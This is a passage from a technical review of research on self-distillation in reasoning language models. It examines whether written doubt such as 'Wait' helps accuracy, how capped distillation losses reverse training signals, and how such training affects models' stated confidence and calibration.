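If the solution does harm, something else must explain why Zhao and colleagues' student improved. Their teacher ran in thinking mode and the student did not, so the student was learning from something close to a stronger model. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* varied the two modes separately from whether the teacher saw the solution. Zhao and colleagues' original method brought no lasting gain when teacher and student used the same mode. The largest gains came from pairing a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student, and they did not depend on the solution. After 100 training steps, students whose teacher saw only the problem scored higher than students whose teacher saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. For the smallest model, the difference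 was 1.4 points, within the margin of error. When the students were tested in thinking mode, the differences were small and neither group consistently scored higher.

Kim and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' recipe on Qwen3-1.7B. The student's answers first became longer and more accurate, but accuracy then declined steadily. When the student and teacher were both in thinking mode, accuracy declined from the start.

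Seeing the solution may not cause all of the harm. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) showed the teacher the full solution, the final answer alone, or an unrelated solved problem. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in every condition. The teacher can't use an unrelated solution to check the student's work, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the tidy style of the example in the prompt. If so, the teacher's writing style would be a risk even when the teacher knows no more than the student.

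## Is it doubt that matters, or the amount of thinking?

Most of the training that suppressed doubt also shortened the answers, so the lost accuracy could have come from either change. Written doubt may give a model information it then uses. Or doubt may merely accompany long reasoning, in which case anything that makes a model reason longer should help just as much.

### Adding doubt and blocking it

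In their paper on information allocation, Kim and colleagues tested doubt directly by inserting phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. Around 15% of these attempts then reached the right answer. At each point where they cut an attempt off, they drew four continuations with each of four phrases, and four with nothing inserted. The wording made little difference, and a phrase that only expressed doubt worked without telling the model to go back.

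The plain continuations control for the benefit of a second try, but not for the effect of inserting new text. GPT-5 judged the failures and found that 55% of the smaller model's wrong solutions and 60% of the larger one's had collapsed, for example into incoherence or repetition. One published attempt repeats the same remark about an algebraic identity up to step 245. Almost any new sentence might break such a loop. A phrase inserted late in an attempt also makes the model keep working when it would otherwise have finished, so the result could be due to the doubt or to the extra thinking. Testing a neutral phrase of the same length would have helped to separate the two.

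The experiment also doesn't show what happens to attempts that were going well. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. A phrase that corrects 15% of the wrong attempts adds 6 points, but the gain disappears if the same phrase makes the model abandon 10% of its right ones. Li and Goyal's models did sometimes reject a right answer that was already in the trace.

Kim and colleagues also tested the reverse by blocking nine doubt markers while two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, solved problems. Accuracy fell by around 10%. The models sometimes used substitutes for the blocked markers, so removing all doubt might lower accuracy further. But the list includes ordinary words such as "check" and "might", and blocking any nine common words could disrupt a model. The result is therefore only weak evidence that doubt itself matters.

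### A bound that assumes most of its conclusion

Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough for a model to settle on an answer. Let H₀ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and η a threshold below which it counts as settled. Suppose that above the threshold, the model writes a doubt token at each step with probability at least ρ, and that each doubt token lowers the uncertainty by at least δ. An average step then removes at least ρδ bits, so the expected number of steps to the threshold is

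E[τ] ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

A model that assigns equal probability to four answers has 2 bits of uncertainty. If 5% of its tokens are doubt tokens and each provides a gain of 0.1 bits, it needs at most 1.9 / 0.005 = 380 tokens on average to reduce its uncertainty to a threshold of 0.1 bits.

The arithmetic is sound, but assuming that every doubt token reduces uncertainty means assuming most of the conclusion. The proof also requires that no other token increases uncertainty. Real traces don't seem to work this way. In the same team's self-distillation paper, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 182.5 doubt markers per problem. At 0.1 bits each, those would remove about 18 bits, far more than the example requires, yet the model solved only 30% of the problems.

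The bound also applies to the model's certainty, not its correctness. If a model has written the premature 70 and gives it a probability of 0.99, it has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. By the example's standard it has already settled, and the theorem guarantees nothing further. A useful "Wait" would have to make the model less certain before it could reach 60.

As evidence for the assumption, Kim and colleagues tracked how strongly a model's internal activations depended on the correct answer during one AIME problem. The dependence stayed high in a model that wrote remarks such as "Wait, let me check" and recovered. It fell to almost nothing in a model that did not recover. The dependence did not rise at "Hmm" alone. This evidence covers one problem and two models, and the model that recovered had also received extra training.

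### How often doubt is justified

Kim and colleagues found a low precision for unprompted doubt, 24.4% on average across four reasoning models. GPT-5 judged 80 responses from each model, using the correct answer and the reasoning up to the doubt. It judged that the reasoning had been on a wrong path in 37.3% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 23.9% for the 32-billion-parameter version, 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Qwen3-14B.

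These low rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models were on a wrong path overall. If they were wrong at 10% of all points and three times as likely to express doubt there as elsewhere, doubt would be quite informative, but its precision would be only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. The same arithmetic may explain why the larger models had lower precision, since a model that errs less often has fewer errors to catch.

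Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared traces with and without doubt on a much larger scale. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models, some of which also take images, on six tests of mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o then marked which of nine behaviours each trace contained. For each behaviour b, the researchers calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

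Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Explicit doubt had a Lift of −13.9 points in text-only models and −16.1 in models that take images. Self-correction, where a model revises an earlier step, had a Lift of +12.4 points in text-only models and +20.1 in models that take images. Reasoning models showed both behaviours far more often than ordinary ones.

Difficulty alone can produce a negative Lift. In the earlier example of filtering, a model solved 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and expressed doubt in 20% of its easy traces and 80% of its hard ones. Doubt made no difference to accuracy on either kind. But if we pool the traces, those with doubt are right 26% of the time and those without it 74%, so the Lift is −48 points.

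Nyandwi and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Qwen3-4B wrote eight traces for each of 250 competition problems, both as a reasoning model and as an ordinary one. The table shows the accuracy differences in percentage points, next to the pooled figures for text-only models.

| Behaviour | All traces pooled | Same question, reasoning | Same question, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
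| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Corrects itself | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Tries alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Confidence fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

For the reasoning model, the negative association with doubt disappeared, so difficulty probably explains much of that association. The association with self-correction became stronger. Among traces where GPT-4o had found a reasoning failure, accuracy was 39 points higher in those with self-correction.

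None of this shows what would happen if a model expressed less doubt, as Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model writes "Wait" whenever an attempt runs into trouble, and only then. Troubled attempts succeed 80% of the time with the word but would succeed 40% of the time without it. Untroubled attempts also succeed 80% of the time. Traces with and without "Wait" are then equally accurate, so the Lift is zero, even though expressing doubt doubles the success rate of troubled attempts.

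The last row of the table deserves the least weight, because GPT-4o was shown the correct answer when it labelled the traces. A judge with the correct answer can easily label a confident wrong answer overconfident. In the pooled text-only traces, 99.6% of those labelled "calibrated" were right, compared with 20.0% of the others, so the label nearly restates whether the answer was correct. The researchers point out that the judge rarely labelled lucky guesses "calibrated", but the same judge decided which answers were lucky. Seeing the correct answer may also have affected the self-correction labels, though probably less, because a revision is visible in the text.

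These results favour a position between the two explanations. Traces that revise a step are more likely to be right, but expressing doubt without revising anything doesn't improve the odds. Training can easily teach a model to express doubt. Two versions of OLMo-3-7B shared a base model but differed in their SFT data. The one trained to reason at length expressed doubt in 33.1% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary one. In the reasoning version, doubt had a Lift of −16.3 points.

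### Moving a model away from its teacher

If a teacher that sees the solution harms a student by making it think less, moving the student away from that teacher might help. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, after seeing two results from ordinary self-distillation. Training Qwen3-1.7B to match the teacher shortened its answers from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the capped loss that Zhao and colleagues had introduced, answers became longer and accuracy rose, even though the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's.

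The cap explains this. The usual loss is Σ t ln(t/s), where t and s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token. Zhao and colleagues capped each term separately to keep a few stylistic words from dominating training. In the earlier example, the student gives "Wait" and "So" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The term for "So" is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.7) = 0.34, and the term for "Wait" is −0.03. With a common cap of 0.05, the term for "So" becomes a constant, so making "So" more probable no longer reduces it. The loss can then fall only if the term for "Wait" becomes more negative, which happens when the student writes "Wait" *more* often.

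Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *When Clipping Reverses Correction*. Let A be the teacher's total probability on tokens whose terms stay under the cap. Without the cap, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is s − t. With the cap, the slope is A·s − t for tokens under it and A·s for tokens over it. For "Wait", the slope changes from +0.29 to 0.01 × 0.3 − 0.01 = −0.007. Training moves against the slope, so the cap turns a strong push away from "Wait" into a weak push towards it.

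He and colleagues used a much smaller cap of 10⁻⁷, which removes the pull towards almost every token that is more probable under the teacher than under the student. They then made the reversal explicit in a method called Teacher Reversal Alignment. It trains the student towards a distribution proportional to s · (s/t)ⁿ, which favours tokens that are more probable under the student. In the example, the target probability for "Wait" is 0.95 with n = 1 and 0.38 with n = 0.1.

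The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts, for the best checkpoint of each method.

| Model and test | Original | Capped loss | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 27.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 27.1 | 48.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 19.2 | 25.8 | 61.0 |
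| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 19.4 | 37.9 | 60.4 |

The best reversed models wrote about four to six times as much as the originals. With n = 1, the answers kept growing until they hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens. By step 60 no model finished an answer, and accuracy was zero.

The gains are large, but He and colleagues kept the Qwen3 models' thinking mode off for the student, the teacher and the tests. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 70.8% on AIME 2024, evidently with thinking mode on. Reversal may therefore have restored a way of reasoning the model already had.

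The AIME 2024 scores are also somewhat inflated, because He et al. chose their checkpoints using the test set: they tested on it every ten steps and reported the highest score. This selection hardly explains the gains on AIME 2025 or on five other tests, which include science and logic.

### What kind of extra thinking helps?

Reversal worked almost as well when the teacher saw the solution to a different, randomly chosen problem. With n = 1, the three models reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% on AIME 2024 after 30 steps. When the right solution and the random one both clearly changed the teacher's probability for a token, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time. Knowing the right solution therefore can't explain most of the gain. The words that shifted most often included "maybe", "wait" and "check", but also "therefore", "since" and "now", so reversal seems to restore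 a whole style of thinking aloud that includes doubt.

The conclusion by He and colleagues that such teachers only switch thinking on and off goes too far. When Radevski and colleagues compared the training signals from relevant and unrelated traces, the unrelated ones gave a signal about half as strong on text problems and about a quarter as strong on problems with images. The signals also differed in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 on text problems and 0.34 on image problems (1 would mean the same direction). In ordinary self-distillation on the image problems, showing the teacher correct traces from a larger model raised the student's accuracy by 11.8 points on problems that the larger model could solve and the student initially could not, compared with 5.1 points on problems that neither could solve. This suggests that the content of a solution can matter. Its correctness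 mattered much less, because traces with wrong final answers gave nearly the same gains.

In He and colleagues' most informative experiment on length, the teacher saw only a final answer. When that answer matched the one in the student's attempt, reversal lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 3,900 to 32,700 tokens, but accuracy peaked at just 16.3%, compared with 39.6% for reversal from a full solution. Seeing a full solution had made the teacher much less likely to write "wait", "so" or "check". Seeing a matching answer had a weaker effect on those words and made the teacher slightly more likely to end the text, so reversing it mostly made the student less likely to stop. The student wrote eight times as much with almost no gain in accuracy, which counts against length as the explanation. But the result doesn't isolate doubt, since words like "so", which don't express doubt, shifted as well.

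Huang and colleagues found that some of the extra length is repetition. They trained Qwen3-4B in four pairs of runs that differed only in whether the loss was capped at 0.05. The capped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many answers that ended in an endless loop. Some looped on punctuation or formatting, and others on phrases such as "Let me compute:". Once it began repeating itself, the capped student was less likely than its teacher to stop, as expected from the reversed slope. No run scored significantly higher than the original model on AIME 2025.

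It is unclear why He and colleagues' capped runs did so much better. They used a far smaller cap, stopped after 100 steps instead of 200, trained with LoRA instead of adjusting every weight, and reported peak scores. In Huang and colleagues' closest pair, with thinking mode off for both student and teacher, accuracy barely changed. He and colleagues attribute the eventual collapse of their reversed models to the length limit, but they measured only accuracy and length, so they can't tell long reasoning from a loop.

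Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, also found that longer answers were not necessarily more accurate. When they used a capped loss and showed the teacher the solution to a different problem, Qwen3-4B improved from 21.1% to 30.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 23.1% when the teacher saw the right problem's solution. The model trained with unrelated solutions wrote less on average, and it still did better when the researchers cut both models' answers off at the same length. When the teacher's only example was the sum 1 + 1, the student wrote 19,029 tokens per answer and scored about 5%. Each condition had a single training run, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

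### More doubt, worse answers

Doubt can also increase without improving accuracy. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with the capped loss and a teacher that saw the solution. The number of doubt markers (ten words such as "wait" and "maybe") per answer rose by 70.9%, while average accuracy on four competitions fell from 46.8% to 42.4%. Training answers grew from 1,100 to 6,100 tokens, but the markers also became more frequent per token, so longer answers don't fully explain the increase.

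The reversed slope might have caused this, but the teacher was also in thinking mode while the student was not, so the student may have picked up doubt from the teacher's style. Either way, the result counts against the idea that more written doubt is better in itself.

To fix this, the researchers trained the student's attention as well as its words. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier position in the text. They took the teacher's attention, dropped the part that fell on the solution, rescaled the rest and trained the student to match it. Accuracy rose to 50.8%, with only 4.4% more doubt markers per answer than in the original model. This student wrote "wait" about half as often per thousand tokens as the student trained on words alone (3.58 against 7.42), and "check" more than twice as often (1.21 against 0.46). This suggests that targeted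 checking helps more than general hesitation, though we can't tell from word counts whether the checks found any errors.

The researchers also capped the loss differently for the two students. The new method limited the total at each position instead of each term. In a control with Qwen3-1.7B, this change alone made almost no difference to accuracy. But that model had not lost accuracy under the old cap, so the control can't rule out that the old cap harmed the larger model.

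Other repairs protect reconsideration by limiting the teacher's influence. In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) train the student towards a mixture proportional to t^(1−α) · s^α, where α grows with the disagreement between teacher and student. If α is 0.5 in the running example, the target for "Wait" is 0.06 instead of the teacher's 0.01, though the student would still learn to write the word much less often than before. On science questions, the method kept average entropy 33% to 98% higher than SDPO did and improved accuracy by up to 4.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from outside the training data, its performance held steady while SDPO's slowly declined. DASD, a related method that they describe, goes further and pushes the student away from the teacher at high-entropy tokens.

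These gains suggest that it helps to leave a model some freedom where it is undecided. However, entropy is not the same as written doubt, since a model can be undecided between two good ways to continue.

Arib and colleagues' improvement over the original model may also depend on the length limit. They stopped test answers at 16,384 tokens, and Kaur and colleagues found that short limits make models that finish early look better than they are. At a limit of 38,000 tokens, the lead over the student trained on words alone narrowed from 8.4 points to 5.8. On AIME 2024, the repaired Qwen3-4B scored 63.3% at the shorter limit, below the 70.8% that Radevski and colleagues measured for the same model without any of this training.

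## What happens to stated confidence

Most users never read a model's reasoning trace. They see the answer and, if they ask, the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Training on cleaned traces could make that estimate too high in two ways. The student might copy the assured tone of the traces, or it might stop writing the alternatives and failed checks that would have given it a reason to lower its estimate.

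### Long traces and stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from six datasets and picked one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC). However, the results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error, so the evidence may cover only five reasoning models.

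The most relevant of them is DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which was trained on R1's long traces using only SFT. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat model. The two models were about equally accurate (73% and 72%), and the distilled model's AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 versus 0.769).

In the three exceptions, the reasoning model was worse than the chat model at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The reasoning version of GLM-4 had a lower AUROC than the chat version on two sets of mathematics questions (0.633 against 0.681 on the harder set), and the reasoning version of EXAONE had a lower AUROC on a set of non-mathematical questions. The questions were multiple-choice, and the chat models tended to report 95% confidence when their answer was among the options and 85% when it was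 missing and they had to choose the nearest one. Yoon and colleagues call the chat models' advantage unearned. A missing option is still a good reason to doubt an answer, but users rarely supply a list of options.

The researchers tested which part of a trace the confidence depends on. They had GPT-4.1 edit the distilled model's traces, then had the distilled model read the edited traces and state its answer and confidence again. One edit removed or paraphrased expressions of doubt such as "maybe". Another removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

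| Trace | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without words of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Neither edit changed accuracy by more than a percentage point. Removing the search harmed calibration the most, leaving the ECE about as high as with no trace. Some of this harm is expected, because a text that contains only the case for an answer will make any reader more confident in it. But developers make the same edit when they shorten traces to their supporting steps.

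Training on traces with the hedges removed made the model more overconfident, but its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and its answers at 95% were mostly right. Deleting words can't add information, so either the hedges had been misleading, or GPT-4.1 could answer many of the questions itself and its rewrites reflected its own judgement of the answers.

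This tested the effect of the text in the model's trace, without changing the model's weights. The researchers also put three of the distilled model's traces into the prompts of chat models, again without changing any weights, and this helped too. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Making reasoning models think longer by adding "Wait," did not reliably help.

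*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same distilled Qwen model on harder questions. The table compares the chat model, listed first, with the distilled model.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7 → 65.7 | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA (science) | 39.4 → 62.6 | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 31.2 → 48.1 | 0.446 → 0.352 | 0.644 → 0.659 |
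| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 42.7 → 73.3 | 0.472 → 0.152 | 0.556 → 0.777 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3 → 7.3 | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2 → 36.3 | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |

The lower ECE on the reasoning tests is weaker evidence of an improvement than the higher AUROC. If both models were overconfident at every level, mean confidence on AIME was about 90% for the distilled model and 85% for the other model. In that case, the distilled model was more confident, and its ECE was lower only because it was also more accurate.

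Zeng and colleagues worry that wrong answers became harder to single out, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve for wrong answers, which fell from 0.959 to 0.753 on AIME. But a random ranking's expected score on this measure equals the error rate, which fell from 0.90 to 0.34. The model's lead over a random ranking therefore grew from 0.06 before distillation to 0.41 after it.

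On the factual tests, ECE rose while accuracy hardly changed, and this was also true for a smaller pair of models. Yoon and colleagues had found the opposite for the same distilled model, but they used far easier questions and made the model assess its confidence inside its trace. Zeng and colleagues counted only attempted questions, and the distilled model attempted many more questions whose answers it did not know.

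Reinforcement learning on top of the distilled model lowered ECE further on all four reasoning tests. On AIME, ECE fell to 0.183 even though accuracy also fell, to 51.3%, so the improvement there can't come from solving more problems.

More thinking by the same model can have the opposite effect. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models became more overconfident when allowed to think longer, especially in their wrong answers. In another test, each model checked its trace for flaws in a second pass and gave a new confidence estimate. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

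### When the teacher has seen the answer

A teacher that is shown the answer could affect stated confidence more directly, because the student may learn to copy the confidence the teacher states. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30% of a set of problems alone and 98% with the full solution in its prompt. A confidence of 0.98 is right for the teacher, but the student works without the solution, so its confidence should average 0.30. If the student reports 0.98 on every problem, its Brier score is 0.67 (lower is better), compared with 0.21 if it reports 0.30.

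Zhang and colleagues formalize this. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of success on question x, and μ(x, z) the chance once the extra material z is known. The student is given only x, so it can't reproduce μ(x, z). Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average of μ(x, z) over the possible z, which is μ(x).

This gap in information does not by itself make the student overconfident. If the teacher saw only a verdict on each of the student's attempts, and 30% were correct, it would report 1 for those and 0 for the rest. A student that learned the average would report 0.30, which is correct. The bias arises because Zhang and colleagues assume, in a later proof, that the teacher sees only helpful material during training. This makes the average of μ(x, z) higher than μ(x).

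On-policy training should be closer to the harmless case, because the teacher assigns probabilities to the confidence stated after the student's own attempt. A teacher that detected a wrong answer could give a higher probability to a low number. But the Qwen3 teachers tested in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* flagged at most about a quarter of the flawed attempts, even when given the solution. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the teacher's prompt also contained a confidence near 1.0. The teacher could copy that number without evaluating the attempt, so some of the overconfidence may come from the prompt.

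Zhang and colleagues trained two models on chemistry questions and on choosing software tools. They used SDPO and a related method, SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), in which the teacher is given an expert's demonstration. Thinking mode was off, so the traces were short. The table shows mean stated confidence in percent and how far it exceeds accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | Confidence before | After SDFT | After SDPO | Excess before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
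|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 | 88.2 | 94.9 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

The paper's figures show that this training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight cases, although the text says the gap widened. Confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. GRPO, which doesn't use a teacher that is shown the answer, left the models about as badly calibrated as SDPO did. Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.169 on chemistry and 0.304 on tools after GRPO, compared with 0.157 and 0.298 after SDPO.

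The damage is clearer in the ranking of answers. On the strict version of AUROC, which gives no credit for ties, Qwen3-8B's score on tools fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT. Almost every answer now had a confidence of about 1.0, so users could no longer use confidence to choose which answers to check. OLMo's score on chemistry also fell, from 0.488 to 0.397. The ranking improved in the other two SDFT settings, and SDPO caused no such collapse. The tool test is also small, apparently 68 problems, since the accuracies reported for the SDFT runs are all multiples of 1/68.

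Calibration did get worse on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained each model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other, and ECE ended above its original level in all four cases. For Qwen3-8B the increases were tiny (from 0.587 to 0.599 on chemistry and from 0.324 to 0.329 on tools). OLMo's ECE on chemistry rose from 0.492 to 0.574, while its accuracy fell by a point. This would be expected if a student that learns to sound sure on one task also sounds surer on another, but only one of the four cases shows the pattern strongly.

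### Hesitant wording and internal confidence

The wording of a trace also conveys confidence, and it need not agree with the model's internal state. Gani and colleagues scored each step of a trace for decisiveness D, using a judge model, and for internal confidence C. They defined faithfulness as

F = 1 − |D − C|

so a step that sounds as sure as the model is scores 1. They estimated C in three ways: from token probabilities, from hidden states (the model's internal activations), and from how often ten fresh continuations agreed with the step.

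Faithfulness fell in the two chat models that became more hesitant after SFT on R1's long traces, because their token confidence did not drop to match. On graduate-level questions, faithfulness measured against token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.60 for the Llama model and from 0.85 to 0.68 for the Qwen model. Measured against hidden states, it fell further, to 0.53 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen.

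These scores depend on how C is scaled. The token measure, for example, is an average log probability divided by 8 and capped at 1, so a different divisor would change every score. Rank correlations avoid this problem. Across the study's models, a trace's decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token confidence but only 0.10 with agreement among fresh continuations. The wording therefore reflects how predictable the text is, but hardly reflects whether the model would take the same step again.

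Distillation did not pass on the teacher's caution either. An 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 sounded more decisive than the full R1 on two difficult exams and had higher token confidence, although it was less accurate. The student's wording reflected its internal confidence much more faithfully than did the wording of Qwen3-8B, which shares its base model (0.79 against 0.55 on one of the exams). But this was partly because the student sounded surer, and it answered only about 6% of that exam's questions correctly, so it was faithful but still badly calibrated.

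### Training the number itself

Several groups have tried to repair stated confidence by giving the model a better target for it. Damani and colleagues do this through the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports exactly p, the expected reward is

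p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward grows with p, so the model can't gain by choosing a clearly wrong answer just to be certain about it. The logarithmic score would create that incentive, because the expected reward would be −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right (p = 0.5) and 0 for one certain to be wrong (p = 0).

"Beyond Binary Rewards" describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Accuracy was similar after ordinary reinforcement learning (63.0%) and RLCR (62.1%), but ECE was 0.37 after the former and 0.03 after the latter. On six unfamiliar datasets, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.40, which ordinary reinforcement learning raised to 0.46 and RLCR lowered to 0.21. AUROC on those datasets was 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.68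 after RLCR. In a mathematics version, the model was first fine-tuned on 500 of its own solutions with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration but markedly reduced accuracy on other subjects, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew.

RLCR can only reinforce confidence numbers that the model already reports. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and can report either 0.9 or 0.3. Reporting 0.3 is better because its expected Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.57 for 0.9, and lower scores are better. The training push towards 0.3 equals the probability that the model reports it times how much its expected score improves on the model's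 current average. If the model reports 0.3 half of the time, the push is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If it reports 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push is 0.01 × 0.356 ≈ 0.0036, about 25 times weaker.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets the target

c = 0.5 · (success rate on the question) + 0.5 · (1 if this answer is right, otherwise 0)

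When the success rate is 30%, right answers get a confidence target of 0.65 and wrong ones get 0.15, so the average target is still 0.30. The researchers then balance the data so that every target value appears equally often. They train the reasoning only on right answers, but they train the confidence on all answers, right or wrong. Discarding the traces with wrong answers would have removed most of the examples of justified low confidence.

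On its own, CalibSFT lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics and from 0.47 to 0.25 on other subjects. But AUROC on the other subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so although the model was less overconfident, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Adding RLCR raised AUROC on those subjects to 0.71 and lowered ECE to 0.18, compared with 0.69 and 0.31 for RLCR alone. CalibSFT improved both measures when combined with each of the five reinforcement learning methods tested.

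Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), still uses a teacher that is shown the answer. The student first attempts each question eight times without help. If three succeed, the method replaces the stated confidence with 0.375 in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt, and training then proceeds as usual. ECE fell in all eight combinations of model, task and training method, with little effect on accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on tools, the worst case for ranking, the strict ranking score recovered from 0.085 to 0.555.

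The benefit carried over unevenly to unfamiliar tasks. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B's mean stated confidence on tools was still 95%, but its accuracy was 65%. After training on tools, its mean confidence on chemistry was 33%, below its accuracy of 44%, but its ECE was 0.358 because its confidence was poorly matched to which answers were correct.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, take the target from the model's hidden states instead. They trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be right. On TriviaQA, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. On three unfamiliar sets of factual questions, the probe's ECE stayed below 0.08, while stated confidence had an ECE between 0.44 and 0.66.

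Their method, Probe-SD, replaces the confidence stated in the model's own traces with the probe's score and trains a student on the edited traces. In one trace, the model incorrectly names York, rather than Glasgow, as the first British European City of Culture, adds that it is "not 100% sure" and reports 85% confidence. Probe-SD changes both mentions of the confidence to the probe's score of 66%. A judge model then keeps only traces whose wording fits the new number.

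The table lists the four methods. The models, tests and starting points differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Source of the target | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward for accurate confidence | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| CalibSFT, compared with no training | Success rate and correctness of the answer | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.25 |
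| CaOPD, compared with SDFT (Qwen3-8B, chemistry) | Student's success rate | 0.49 → 0.27 | 0.60 → 0.36 |
| Probe-SD, compared with no training (Qwen3-14B) | Probe of hidden states | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.54 → 0.11 |

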